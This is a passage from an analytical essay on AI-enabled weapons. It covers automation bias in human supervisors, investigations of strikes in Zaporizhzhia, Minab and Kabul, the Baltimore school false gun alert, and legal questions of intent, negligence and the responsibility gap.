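An invented example shows how much the bias could matter. A model flags 200 people, 100 armed and 100 unarmed. A supervisor who judges each picture independently rejects 80 of the unarmed people and 10 of the armed ones, and so approves 110 attacks, 20 of them (18%) on unarmed people. A supervisor who sees "armed, 0.93" beside each picture and tends to believe it rejects only 40 of the unarmed people and 5 of the armed ones, and so approves 155 attacks, 60 of them (39%) on unarmed people. The bias triples the number of attacks on unarmed people, though the check is still better than none, since without it half the attacks would be on unarmed people.

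Before a weapon enters service, testers can measure how much its labels bias supervisors. In an exercise, they can show supervisors pictures of unarmed people labelled "armed" with a high score, and count how many attacks the supervisors approve. Other supervisors judge the same pictures without the label. The difference between the two groups' approval rates is an estimate of the bias. The pictures should include people holding tools that look like rifles, because a supervisor who reliably rejects the label when someone's hands are empty may still accept it when the person is holding a hoe.

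Telling supervisors to distrust the machine only partly solves the problem. After a long run of false alarms, they may start rejecting correct classifications too, and a crew facing a real missile has little time to hesitate.

### The crisp packet in Baltimore

A school security system in Maryland shows how a false alarm can persist even after a person has corrected it. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating a packet of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. The county's schools use an Omnilert system that searches video from about 7,000 cameras for guns, and it flagged the packet as a possible gun.

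The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, gives the fullest account of what followed. Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image, judged that it appeared to show a gun, and passed it to the school district within seconds. The district's security department reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it.

The school's principal, Kate Smith, had also received the alert, at about 7 p.m., but did not know it had been cancelled. She contacted the police officer assigned to the school, who called the county police. Officers arrived, pointed their guns at Allen, handcuffed him, searched him and found the crisp packet.

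Allen told a local television station that about eight police cars had come. *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, by Tsui and Sottile, quotes him as saying, "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" He had been holding the packet with both hands and one finger out. Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen held it, and said the image still looks like a gun to most people. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of crisps. The company has not released it, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

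Omnilert expressed regret but said "the process functioned as intended: to prioritize safety and awareness through rapid human verification". That is reasonable if the process means only detection and human review. A system that sends anything resembling a gun to reviewers will produce some false alarms, and reviewers did catch this one. But the schools presumably wanted armed police to come only when someone might have a weapon, so if the process also includes the police response and the handcuffing, it did not work as they intended.

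Omnilert's human reviewers saw the same image that had misled the software and repeated its error. The district's security staff corrected the error, but the principal acted on the alert without hearing of their decision. A third reviewer would not have helped unless that person's decision also reached her, but requiring the security department to confirm the alert before anyone called the police probably would have helped.

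The nearby Charles County district uses the same system but sends alerts only to its security team, which reviews them before involving the police. Its safety director told The Banner that there had been no false positives. He also described contacting parents when flagged children had been playing with toy weapons, so he evidently doesn't count a toy gun as a false positive, which matters when comparing the two districts' error rates.

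A supervised weapon can fail in the same way as the Baltimore alert if a cancellation has to reach it before it attacks. Designers can avoid this by making every target designation expire unless someone confirms it, so that a lost message prevents an attack instead of allowing one. The police in Baltimore also got close enough to search Allen and discover the mistake, which no one could do if a weapon attacked in response to the alert.

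### Commanders' intent and unpredictable weapons

In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States argued that the main issue is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. On this view, a person doesn't have to approve each attack, and autonomy can sometimes bring the result closer to what the commander wanted. For example, a missile that steers itself towards a tank may be less likely than an unguided shell to hit a neighbouring house.

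The ICRC's position starts from what the user can foresee, and it wants unpredictable autonomous weapons banned. In the Los Angeles Times report on the ICRC's joint appeal with the UN in August 2026, "unpredictable" means that a human operator can't predict the outcome once the weapon is deployed.

Taken literally, that ban would cover almost every autonomous weapon. Nobody who launches a Harpy knows which radar it will hit, and the crew of a missile defence system doesn't know which missile will arrive next. The ICRC would restrict rather than ban most existing uses of such weapons, so it must mean something narrower. A workable version would depend on whether the user can foresee what kinds of people and objects the weapon will attack, and in which conditions it will make mistakes.

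Scharre's description of complex systems supports this narrower version. He says they may behave safely and predictably in most conditions, so they are not simply unpredictable. But nobody can verify their behaviour in all conditions, so operators may not know where the systems will fail and can't avoid those conditions.

A defender of the American view could answer that commanders have always relied on averages. Artillery officers don't know where each shell will land, only how widely the shells will scatter around the point they aim at. If testing shows that a weapon with learned target recognition errs less often, prohibiting it for being unpredictable might seem odd.

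That answer works quite well for the limits that ordinary code can check. Before the drone took off, the commander could predict that it would make at most one attack, within an hour and within two kilometres of the crossroads. But the comparison with artillery is weak for the choice of target. Unlike the scatter of shells, the drone's errors may depend on what a farmer is carrying and whether the light has faded, whatever the commander intended.

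The ICRC therefore seems to have the stronger position on weapons that choose between people, at least while nobody can predict whom the model will mistake for a fighter. Its case is weaker for a weapon that attacks only warships in waters without civilian shipping, even if that weapon also uses a learned model. Limits on where and when such a weapon operates exclude most of the objects it could wrongly attack.

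## Telling a human decision from a system failure

The drone that killed the man with the hoe stayed within all six of its limits, so an investigator can't learn why he died by checking them. Someone may have wanted him dead. An operator may have confused him with a fighter, or the model may have mistaken his hoe for a rifle. The drone may also have been aiming at another man and missed. These strikes can look the same from the ground, but they call for different remedies and have different legal consequences.

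### The investigator's steps

Investigators' most urgent job is to secure the flight log, the pictures the model received, the settings on the day and the exact version of the model before anyone overwrites them. The manufacturer's current copy of the model is a poor substitute because the company may have retrained it since the strike. Investigators can check the version with a file fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one of the model's numbers changes. A mismatch with the fingerprint of the model the legal reviewer approved is already a serious finding. Investigators also need records of what people did, such as orders, messages and a recording of the operator's screen.

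The investigator must then establish what people intended. Documents from before the strike are the best evidence, because honest witnesses can be wrong about what they saw. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members said the aircraft had been descending towards the ship, but the US Navy's inquiry could check their account against the ship's recorded data, which showed the aircraft climbing throughout.

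Next, the investigator compares the intention with the specification and the settings. Suppose the commander's order was to attack "fighters on the ridge", but the target in the specification was "armed people" and the area in the settings included a village below the ridge. The weapon could then attack an armed guard in the village while following both its specification and its settings. The investigator needs to find out who wrote each document and whether the commander had read it.

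The investigator replays the sensor data by feeding the stored pictures to the same model with the same settings. If the hoe scores 0.93 again, a temporary computer fault is an unlikely explanation, and the investigator can start changing the picture to see what raised the score. If it scores 0.40, the replay differs from the original run, perhaps because the investigator has the wrong version of the model or because a fault corrupted the picture before it reached the model. A difference between 0.930 and 0.931 means little, since computers round numbers differently.

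A replay needs the same picture that the model received. Many drones save compressed video, and when an object is only a few pixels wide, compression can remove the detail that produced the score. The replay also can't establish what the man was carrying. The investigator needs separate evidence for that, such as the hoe beside his body or a neighbour's account, because otherwise they would be checking the model against the same picture it misclassified.

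Finally, the investigator asks who knew what, and whether they knew it in time to act. A tester may have reported that the model flags farm tools at dusk, in a document that never reached the commander. The organisation then had the information, but the commander didn't know about it. Interviewers should question people separately, before showing them the replay.

### Six kinds of outcome

The findings fall into six kinds. Each row of the table gives a different explanation for the death of the man with the hoe.

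| Kind | What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that was chosen | A commander knew he was a farmer and wanted him dead, or accepted his death in order to hit someone else | Orders, messages, an estimate of expected civilian deaths |
| A person's mistake of fact | An operator watched the video, took him for a gunman and marked him | The operator marked him without a label from the model |
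| A wrong specification faithfully executed | The specification counted any long object on a shoulder as a weapon | The replay gives "armed", and so do the written instructions |
| A recognition error | The specification excluded tools, but the model scored the hoe at 0.93 | The replay gives "armed", but the written instructions give "unarmed" |
| A navigation or mechanical fault | The drone selected an armed man 60 metres away, and a jammed control surface sent it into the farmer | The recorded aim point is far from the point of impact |
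| Enemy interference | A false satellite signal led the drone outside its area | The recorded position conflicts with landmarks in the video |

An investigator can't distinguish a recognition error from a wrong specification by replaying the incident alone, because the model's output is the same in both cases. The investigator also has to read the instructions given to annotators. The order of events helps distinguish an operator's mistake from the model's. If the operator marked a person as a target before the software drew a box around him, the mistake was the operator's own. If the operator approved a box the software had already drawn, the operator may have added little to the model's mistake.

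A strike can also belong to more than one kind, as the loss of the Tornado in 2003 did. For each cause, investigators can ask whether the strike would still have happened if that cause alone had been absent. If the answer is no for more than one cause, calling any of them *the* cause would be misleading.

### What is lost without logs

Without the camera's images, investigators cannot rerun the recognition software on them, and a recognition error becomes hard to tell from a fault in the camera or computer. Without a flight record, they may not know whether the weapon selected the wrong person or selected the right one and missed. If nobody recorded the operator's screen, they may be unable to tell how much the software influenced the operator's decision.

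Sometimes investigators can't even establish whether a strike used AI. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that when the US department was pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Without that information, investigators and critics can't tell whether a recognition error occurred.

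Attack drones are especially hard to investigate because they usually destroy their own computers, and a drone without a radio can't transmit its log before it explodes. Investigators then have to examine drones of the same type that failed to detonate. From these they can learn what the software was able to do, but not what it did on the fatal flight. The evidence also tends to be split between the two sides of the war, with the wreckage and witnesses on the side under attack and the orders held by the attacker.

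### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

All of these difficulties arise in the Zaporizhzhia strike. A small Russian Molniya drone was flying towards a petrol station when it hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Outsiders know about the strike mostly from a New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic specialists.

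Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, lists the evidence that the drone was autonomous. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals, and drones of this type had cameras and minicomputers but no antennas. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that missing antennas would not prove that a drone chose its own target, because it could have followed a programmed route. The minicomputer's unencrypted contents are better evidence, because Ukrainian experts said they included terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone was trained to attack.

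Ukrainian officials say this computer came from the drone that struck the city. But the two wrecks they showed reporters were from other drones, which had not exploded, and Meduza notes that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the article. Outsiders can therefore be more confident about the capabilities of this type of drone than about how the fatal one behaved.

The reports agree fairly well about intention. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says that people launched the drone towards the petrol station and onboard software selected the final aim point, probably the propane tanks. Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei* adds that the drones' training covered a range of targets, including petrol stations.

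So people chose the site, and in that respect they chose the harm. A petrol station is civilian unless its use has made it a military objective, which none of these reports suggests. But the three people died where they did because the drone, according to The Insider, failed to get around a building near the station. It would have hit the wall even with perfect recognition software. If it had cleared the building, it would have exploded among propane tanks, perhaps killing more people.

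Nothing in the reports shows that the software mistook a person or a building for a tank. The drone might have steered at the wall because something on it looked like a tank, but only the pictures from that flight could settle this. Saying that an AI drone killed three civilians may suggest that the machine misjudged whom to attack, which the evidence doesn't support.

Even the flight failure is hard to classify. If the drone had no means of avoiding buildings, it flew as designed, and the specification was at fault. If it had an avoidance system that broke down, this was a navigation fault. Ukrainian gunfire could also have knocked the drone off course, which would count as enemy interference, though no report mentions this.

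### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles struck a primary school in Minab that American planners had listed as a military site. The missiles did not select their own targets. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry, citing anonymous officials.

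The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images suggest that a wall separated the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database as dating from the 1980s and still relying heavily on manual entry.

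Officials blame outdated intelligence, and The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. This explanation may be incomplete, because a picture taken seven years before the strike would date from about 2019, when the walls and the pitch were already there. Unless the picture was poor, someone who examined it closely should have had doubts.

The planners had little time for that. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven's targeting software cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence but could not explain why they expected this. Maven's maker, Palantir, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

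The Pentagon had cut its teams that specialised in reducing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of these teams reviewed the site. Such a review was customary but not mandatory, and the Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether one would have caught the error. According to The Decoder, it is also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, another optional step, which checks the intelligence behind each target.

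#### The death toll and the inquiry

The number of deaths is still uncertain. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150, including at least 123 children, and YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) cites a UN fact-finding mission's figure of at least 156. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives the Iranian authorities' total as 168. The authorities' early breakdown listed "at least 110" schoolchildren, but its 66 boys and 54 girls add up to 120. With the 26 teachers and four parents, the total is 150. The International Commission of Jurists (2026) reports at least 175, and Hehir gives the highest figure, nearly 200.

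The Pentagon's inquiry began in March 2026, and by September officials said it had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until at least after the elections. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing it, but that deadline would have little effect while the Pentagon says the investigation is still open. On 22 November the Russian site 72news.ru, relaying The Atlantic, reported that the reasons for the strike had still not been given.

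#### Sorting the strike

A navigation fault seems unlikely, because the UN mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the neighbouring military site had hit the school by accident (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*).

A recognition error has not been shown either, since no report says that a learned model classified an image of the school as a naval base. The label came from an old database entry, though software may still have passed the mistake on. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a preliminary assessment by Central Command that the site was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Klare also says that it is unclear whether AI played a role in the strike. To settle this, the Pentagon would need to publish what Maven displayed and which of its recommendations people accepted.

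The general description of the target was sound, since commanders did want to attack the Revolutionary Guard's naval forces, but the entry for one building was false. On the reported facts, Minab was therefore a mistake of fact, to which many people contributed over several years, rather than a case of missiles correctly executing a wrong specification.

This can be consistent with the UN mission's findings, which Anzalone summarises as saying that the United States intentionally targeted a school building, because people can aim at a building on purpose without knowing that it is a school. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and said its failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". SABC News' *US may have committed 'war crimes' in Iran* explains that "reasonable grounds" means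 a credible basis for further investigation. To show that anyone chose to kill schoolchildren, an investigator would need evidence that a person who approved the target knew it was a school. The 2019 note would be such evidence only if that person had read it.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, American forces in Kabul were expecting another attack, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. They used a drone to follow Zemari Ahmadi, the aid worker mentioned earlier, in his white Toyota for about eight hours. The people watching him mistook the water containers in the car for explosives, and the missile strike killed ten civilians, including Ahmadi.

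*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) attributes the error to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret facts to fit one's goals and beliefs. In 2021, the US Air Force's inspector general had also cited confirmation bias, along with poor communication. The missile hit the car it was aimed at, and there is no public report that a recognition model labelled the car or the containers. Outsiders can't rule out that software helped draw attention to the car, but from what is known, this was a person's mistake of fact.

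Lack of time is a less convincing explanation here than at Minab. The analysts watched for eight hours, but they fitted each new observation to the belief they already held. Automation bias is also a weak explanation, because nobody has shown that a machine gave them the wrong answer.

The mistake resembles a model's false positive in that the analysts took a harmless object for a weapon, but an investigator has to study it differently. An investigator can rerun a model on the same picture with only the object changed. The Kabul analysts can't watch the video afresh now that they know how it ended, but they can give reasons, which the investigator can compare with their messages from the time. The investigator could also show the video to new analysts, telling only half of them to expect an attack. If that half saw explosives much more often, expectation would probably have been an important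 cause.

### The dispute over "human error"

According to Klare, American officials told the New York Times in March that the Minab strike probably resulted from "human error in wartime" rather than new technology. Two lawyers who wrote about the strike in April disagree about how useful that distinction is.

Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues that the real problem is how the Pentagon selects targets, whether or not it uses AI. She compares Minab with Kabul and with a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. She also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people to prevent such mistakes before it abandoned the effort. Crootof thinks it would be wrong to blame AI for Minab, even if it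 turns out to have played a role.

The legal researcher Natali Gbele makes the opposing case in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). A person may make the final decision, she argues, but software has already filtered, selected and presented the information behind it. Because of this and automation bias, she concludes that having a person decide isn't enough, and that commanders who rely on such systems must check the systems as well as the target.

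Gbele's argument is conditional, because in April she did not know whether Maven had helped select the school. Some of her points also fit Minab poorly. She worries that people can't see how an AI system reaches a classification, but an old database entry is not opaque in that way, since anyone with access could have looked up its date. She also mentions that journalists identified the school from public sources. This suggests staff could have done so too, which tends to support Crootof.

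Crootof's best-known example of automation bias shows that investigators can miss a design problem if they stop at human error and don't ask why the error was easy to make. She says the *Vincennes* crew trusted a system that had marked the airliner as a fighter. The Navy's inquiry found instead that the ship's system had worked well and that the crew had misread accurate data under stress. But the display did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare successive altitude readings within a few minutes, which made the data easy to misread.

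#### Why the blame can't be divided exactly

An invented example shows why investigators can't split such an error neatly between people and software. Suppose ten of 1,000 listed targets are no longer military. Analysts who check the imagery themselves catch 80% of these, and a civilian-harm team then catches half of the rest, leaving one wrong target.

| Change | Wrong targets remaining |
|---|---|
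| None | 1 |
| The military disbands the team | 2 |
| Analysts rely on software to flag old data, and catch only 30% | 3.5 |
| Both | 7 |

Disbanding the team adds one wrong target on its own, and relying on the software adds 2.5. Together they add six. The remaining 2.5 come from combining the two changes, because each removes a check that would have caught errors the other lets through. An investigator could cite the same seven wrong targets as evidence of either human error or AI error.

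The later reporting on Minab supports such a mixture, since officials named both the staff cuts and the reliance on Maven. Crootof seems right about who should have prevented the strike, because the Pentagon chose the software, cut the teams and set the pace. She also accepts that AI can increase the speed, scale and overconfidence of bad decisions. Gbele better explains what an investigation must cover. If staff expected Maven to warn them about old data, investigators need to find out whether they got that idea from their training, the screen or a sales presentation. "Human error" is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't explain why several people missed the same thing.

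To test whether Maven's display contributed to the error, researchers could give the same file on the school to analysts who don't know the site. Half would see it through Maven's display and half as raw imagery with the dates visible. If both groups missed the school equally often, the display would probably not be to blame. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to look for intelligence that would disqualify a target, according to a person familiar with the work. That suggests such a check was possible, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned, because nobody has shown that it was supposed to make this check.

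### Differences of kind and of degree

Knowingly attacking a farmer is different in kind from attacking him in the honest belief that he is a gunman. Carelessness in making that mistake is a matter of degree, since the operator may have checked thoroughly, glanced at the screen or ignored an obvious warning. The UN mission used the phrase "beyond negligence" for Minab, which places it towards the worse end of that range but does not imply that anyone knew children were inside.

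A person's mistake about a target also differs in kind from a recognition error by a weapon that selects its own targets. In Kabul, people had a false belief about Zemari Ahmadi. Nobody had any belief about the man with the hoe, because the operators had only described a class of people and the model had produced a number. When a person has to approve the model's output, the difference becomes one of degree. A supervisor who studies the video and agrees with a wrong label has made his own mistake, but one who presses "approve" after two seconds has contributed almost nothing to the decision. Most supervisors will fall somewhere in between.

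In principle, we can tell a wrong specification from a recognition error by checking whether the model's output matches the written instructions. This is harder when the instructions are vague. If they said only "weapon" and never mentioned tools, the manufacturer could blame whoever wrote them, and the writer could answer that everybody knows a hoe is not a weapon.

The hardest distinction to make is between a system failure and harm that was chosen. Suppose a commander allows ten attacks over the earlier crowd of 1,000, about five of them on unarmed people. Each of those five is a recognition error. But if he had read the test report and knew the base rate, he expected these errors, and could call them unintended only in the sense that he didn't know which people would die. If he had expected one attack in 10,000 to be wrongful, most people would call such an attack an accident. No error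 rate marks the point at which accepting a risk becomes choosing the harm, so an investigator should report both the rate the commander knew about when he launched the weapon and the kind of error that followed.

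## Who answers for a strike nobody intended

A judge has to decide whether a commander who knew a weapon's error rate committed a crime by launching it, and the answer differs between treaties and between countries. An investigator can report the error rate the commander knew about without deciding whether the launch was a crime.

The commander who launched the drone that killed the man with the hoe may have read in a test report that the model wrongly flags 30% of unarmed people who carry farm tools at dusk, in which case she knew of the risk. If the report was in her inbox and she never opened it, she should have known. Or testers may have tried farm tools at dusk and found no errors, because the model fails only when low sun catches a wet blade, which nobody had thought to test. In that case she could not have known, though the farmer dies in the same way in all three.

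### What a prosecutor must prove about the mind

To prove that a civilian's death was a war crime, a prosecutor must prove the accused's state of mind, called the mental element, as well as the death itself. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compare the two treaties that matter most here, Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

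| State of mind | The commander… | Enough under the Protocol? | Enough under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | wants the farmer dead | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect intent | is practically certain that the weapon will attack farmers | Yes | Yes |
| Recklessness or *dolus eventualis* | foresees that it may attack farmers and launches it anyway | Yes, on the usual reading | Recklessness probably not, *dolus eventualis* disputed |
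| Negligence | does not foresee the risk, but should | No | No |

In English-speaking legal systems, recklessness means taking an unjustifiable risk that one has foreseen. *Dolus eventualis*, a similar concept in continental European law, also requires that the person accepts the harm or is indifferent to it. A commander who launches the drone while hoping that the farmers have gone home might be reckless without accepting their deaths, though lawyers have long disagreed about the boundary between the two concepts.

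The Protocol requires that the accused acted "wilfully". Under the ICRC's commentary, this includes people who accept that harm may happen without being sure it will. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia likewise held that the crime of attacking civilians covers recklessness but not negligence.

The Rome Statute generally requires "intent and knowledge", which includes awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads this as excluding both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, and cites the International Criminal Court's Katanga case. Bo and colleagues are more cautious, reporting that many scholars exclude recklessness but that *dolus eventualis* is still debated, partly because the article on attacks against civilians has its own word, "intentionally". Their caution seems justified,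 because judges have not had to apply these words to an autonomous weapon, and Bo knew of no such prosecution in 2025.

The Protocol also requires that the attack kill or seriously injure someone, whereas under the Rome Statute it is enough to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, even if it misses.

National law can go further than either treaty. Crootof (2016) notes in *War Torts* that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecution for war crimes committed negligently, and that American military law punishes some negligent killings. In 1921 a German court convicted a captain of causing "death through culpable negligence" after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill wounded enemies. Whether the commander is convicted may therefore depend as much on which country tries her as on what she knew.

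### When a known error rate becomes a choice

The commander who read the report did not want the model to fail, so the farmer's death is still a system failure. But she decided to launch, knowing the odds. How much she knew depends on both the error rate and how many farmers she expected the drone to encounter.

| People with tools wrongly flagged | Farmers in view per launch | Launches | Chance of flagging at least one farmer |
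|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| 30% | 10 | 1 | 97% |
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 99% |

These figures are for independent errors. If the fading light causes the model to misidentify either all ten farmers or none, the 97% falls to 30%.

With one farmer in view, she knowingly took a serious risk. A court could convict her if it accepts recklessness, but probably not if it requires near-certainty. If ten farmers were in view and the weapon's errors were independent, a prosecutor could argue that she was practically certain it would select a civilian, which would be enough under both treaties.

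The last row is harder. An operator who makes one of the fifty launches takes a 10% risk that the weapon will select a farmer. The officer who authorises all fifty can be almost sure that it will, although she can't say which farmer or on which evening. It seems right to judge her by the larger risk, since she decided on the whole series. But any general who fires enough shells over a long war can also be almost sure that some will kill civilians, and few people would call every such general a war criminal.

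These cases differ in whether the risk was justifiable. If the report also gives an error rate of 1% at noon, waiting until then would have cut the chance of flagging at least one of ten farmers from 97% to 10%. A prosecutor would ask what she expected to gain by launching at dusk. The known error rate proves that she took the risk, but whether she was justified in taking it depends partly on her alternatives.

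A written error rate is also useful evidence of what someone foresaw. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an article by Bo which finds that in most cases where people and machines work together, even *dolus eventualis* could be too demanding a standard for conviction. The machine changes what its users notice and believe. An operator who sees only "armed, 0.93" may never consider that the man could be a farmer, but a commander who has read that the system mistakes 30% of people with farm tools for armed people can't easily claim to have overlooked that possibility.

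### The report nobody opened

The commander who left the report unopened was negligent, but neither treaty makes such negligence a war crime. The law therefore gives officers a reason not to read test reports. If an officer avoided a report because she suspected what was in it, judges can weaken this incentive by treating her as if she had known, though the suspicion would be hard to prove.

Her share of the blame depends partly on how the information reached her. Bo and colleagues point out that nobody in a military can know everything, so users are entitled to assume that a weapon's developers and testers acted in good faith. The weapon's manual can include legal reviewers' findings. If it said "by day only" and she launched at dusk, a prosecutor could use the manual as evidence of what she knew. If the figure was on page 212 of an engineering annex, whoever put it there may bear most of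 the fault.

She may also have broken the duty to take precautions, which includes doing everything feasible to verify targets. That duty binds her state, but breaching it is not in itself a war crime, though it could lead to disciplinary measures in some countries.

#### Why command responsibility rarely helps

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is guilty if subordinates under her effective control committed war crimes, she knew or should have known, and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine seems the obvious remedy because it doesn't require actual knowledge. The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute used the slightly narrower phrase "had reason to know", which its judges read as requiring information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. A report the commander never opened might well qualify.

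Command responsibility is hard to apply here because it requires that someone under the commander committed a crime. The drone has no state of mind, and the operator who launched it on her order had never heard of the report. Some lawyers argue that a commander's relationship to an autonomous weapon resembles her relationship to a soldier. That is hard to reconcile with the principle, already agreed by states in the UN talks, that people should not anthropomorphise these weapons.

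The doctrine would apply if the operator had read the report and launched the drone anyway. Where recklessness is enough, the operator might be guilty of a war crime, and the commander could be guilty of failing to prevent it.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) asks whether one robot's unlawful act would warn a commander about that robot alone or about every robot of the same make. With learned target recognition, it seems fairly clear that one farmer's death would be a warning about every copy with the same weights, because they all make the same mistake about the same picture. Bo and colleagues cite a related suggestion that a commander is negligent if she knows of a more accurate software version and doesn't install it. She would have a better excuse for not updating a learned system, because retraining can also introduce new errors.

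#### The supervisor who does nothing

A supervisor might see the hoe on the screen in time to veto the attack and do nothing. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a similar case, in which a weapon set to attack a tank attacks a bus full of civilians. In some legal systems, a failure to act can count as committing a crime, but Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that this seems limited to crimes defined by their result. The Protocol's crime could fit because it requires a death or serious injury, but the Rome Statute's crime consists of directing the attack, and the states that drafted the Statute rejected a general rule on failures to act.

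This uncertainty matters more as people's work shifts from launching attacks to watching them. Bo expects prosecutions to focus increasingly on failures to supervise and on what risks people could foresee.

#### Whether to punish negligence

Lawmakers could close part of this gap by making it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon negligently. Crootof opposes the idea. She argues that fatal accidents are so common in war that every commander would become a war criminal, and prosecutors would either choose cases for political reasons or bring none. A rule for autonomous weapons alone would also be hard to defend if equally careless use of a bomb went unpunished.

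Her warning is convincing for ordinary carelessness, but less so for gross negligence, such as ignoring a manual that forbids use at dusk. The national laws she cites already punish some negligent killings by soldiers without making every commander a criminal. One can still fairly object to giving a grossly negligent officer the same "war criminal" label as someone who set out to kill farmers, but a separate, lesser offence would meet that objection.

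### The claim that no one can fairly be blamed

When the commander could not have known, nobody can be convicted under either treaty. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, states that if an algorithm carries out the conduct, no human has the state of mind that the crime requires. Philosophers have made the broader claim that nobody can fairly be blamed morally either.

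Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can control it and predict what it will do. Matthias argued that the maker of a machine that learns can't, in principle, predict its later behaviour, so blaming the maker would be unjust. In his view, society must therefore either do without such machines or accept that no one will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

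In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to weapons by considering who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the users that the weapon could choose wrongly, and they no longer control what it chooses. The commander can't control its choice either, so blaming her would be unfair. The machine can't meaningfully suffer punishment. Sparrow thinks fighting justly requires that someone can be responsible for each death, so he concludes that militaries should not use such weapons.

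Neither argument holds for the commander who had read the report. She couldn't predict that the model would flag this farmer, but she could predict that it would flag about three in ten like him. Not knowing whom the bullet will hit doesn't excuse a person who fires into a crowd. The commander who didn't open the report can also be blamed, even if no court could convict her of a war crime. That is a gap in the law, which a legislature could close.

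The argument is strongest when nobody could have known about the wet blade. Even then, Matthias's reasoning fits best when a machine keeps learning in use, and some states have said they would never deploy weapons that do. If the weights stay fixed after training, testers can narrow the range of surprises before launch, and a strike counts as unforeseeable only if they seriously tried to do so. Crootof is right that knowing in general that autonomous weapons can fail shouldn't put a commander on notice of every failure, just as knowing that soldiers sometimes commit crimes doesn't put a commander on notice of every crime. But if testers never tested the weapon at dusk, the commander could hardly call a failure at dusk unforeseeable.

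#### What the critics can and can't show

Critics of the gap look for blame earlier in the process. Bo describes control over these weapons as distributed among programmers, data labellers, reviewers and commanders. For her, the weapon's error is often the last in a series of human and machine errors, so looking only at the launch misses most of the decisions that matter. This is a good reply when somebody in the series did something wrong, for example if an engineer noticed the problem with wet blades and kept quiet to meet a deadline.

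Even then, convicting the engineer would be difficult. The Rome Statute requires that someone who helps with a crime act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and the engineer was trying to deliver the system on time. Investigators would also have to trace the decision through several teams or companies.

Bo's reply helps less if everyone took reasonable care, because spreading responsibility among more people doesn't make any of them blameworthy. Blame may also fall on the wrong person. Bo cites aviation research which found that people kept blaming pilots as automated systems took over more of the flying. A drone operator could easily be blamed in the same way, since investigators can find the person who pressed the button more quickly than the person who chose the training images.

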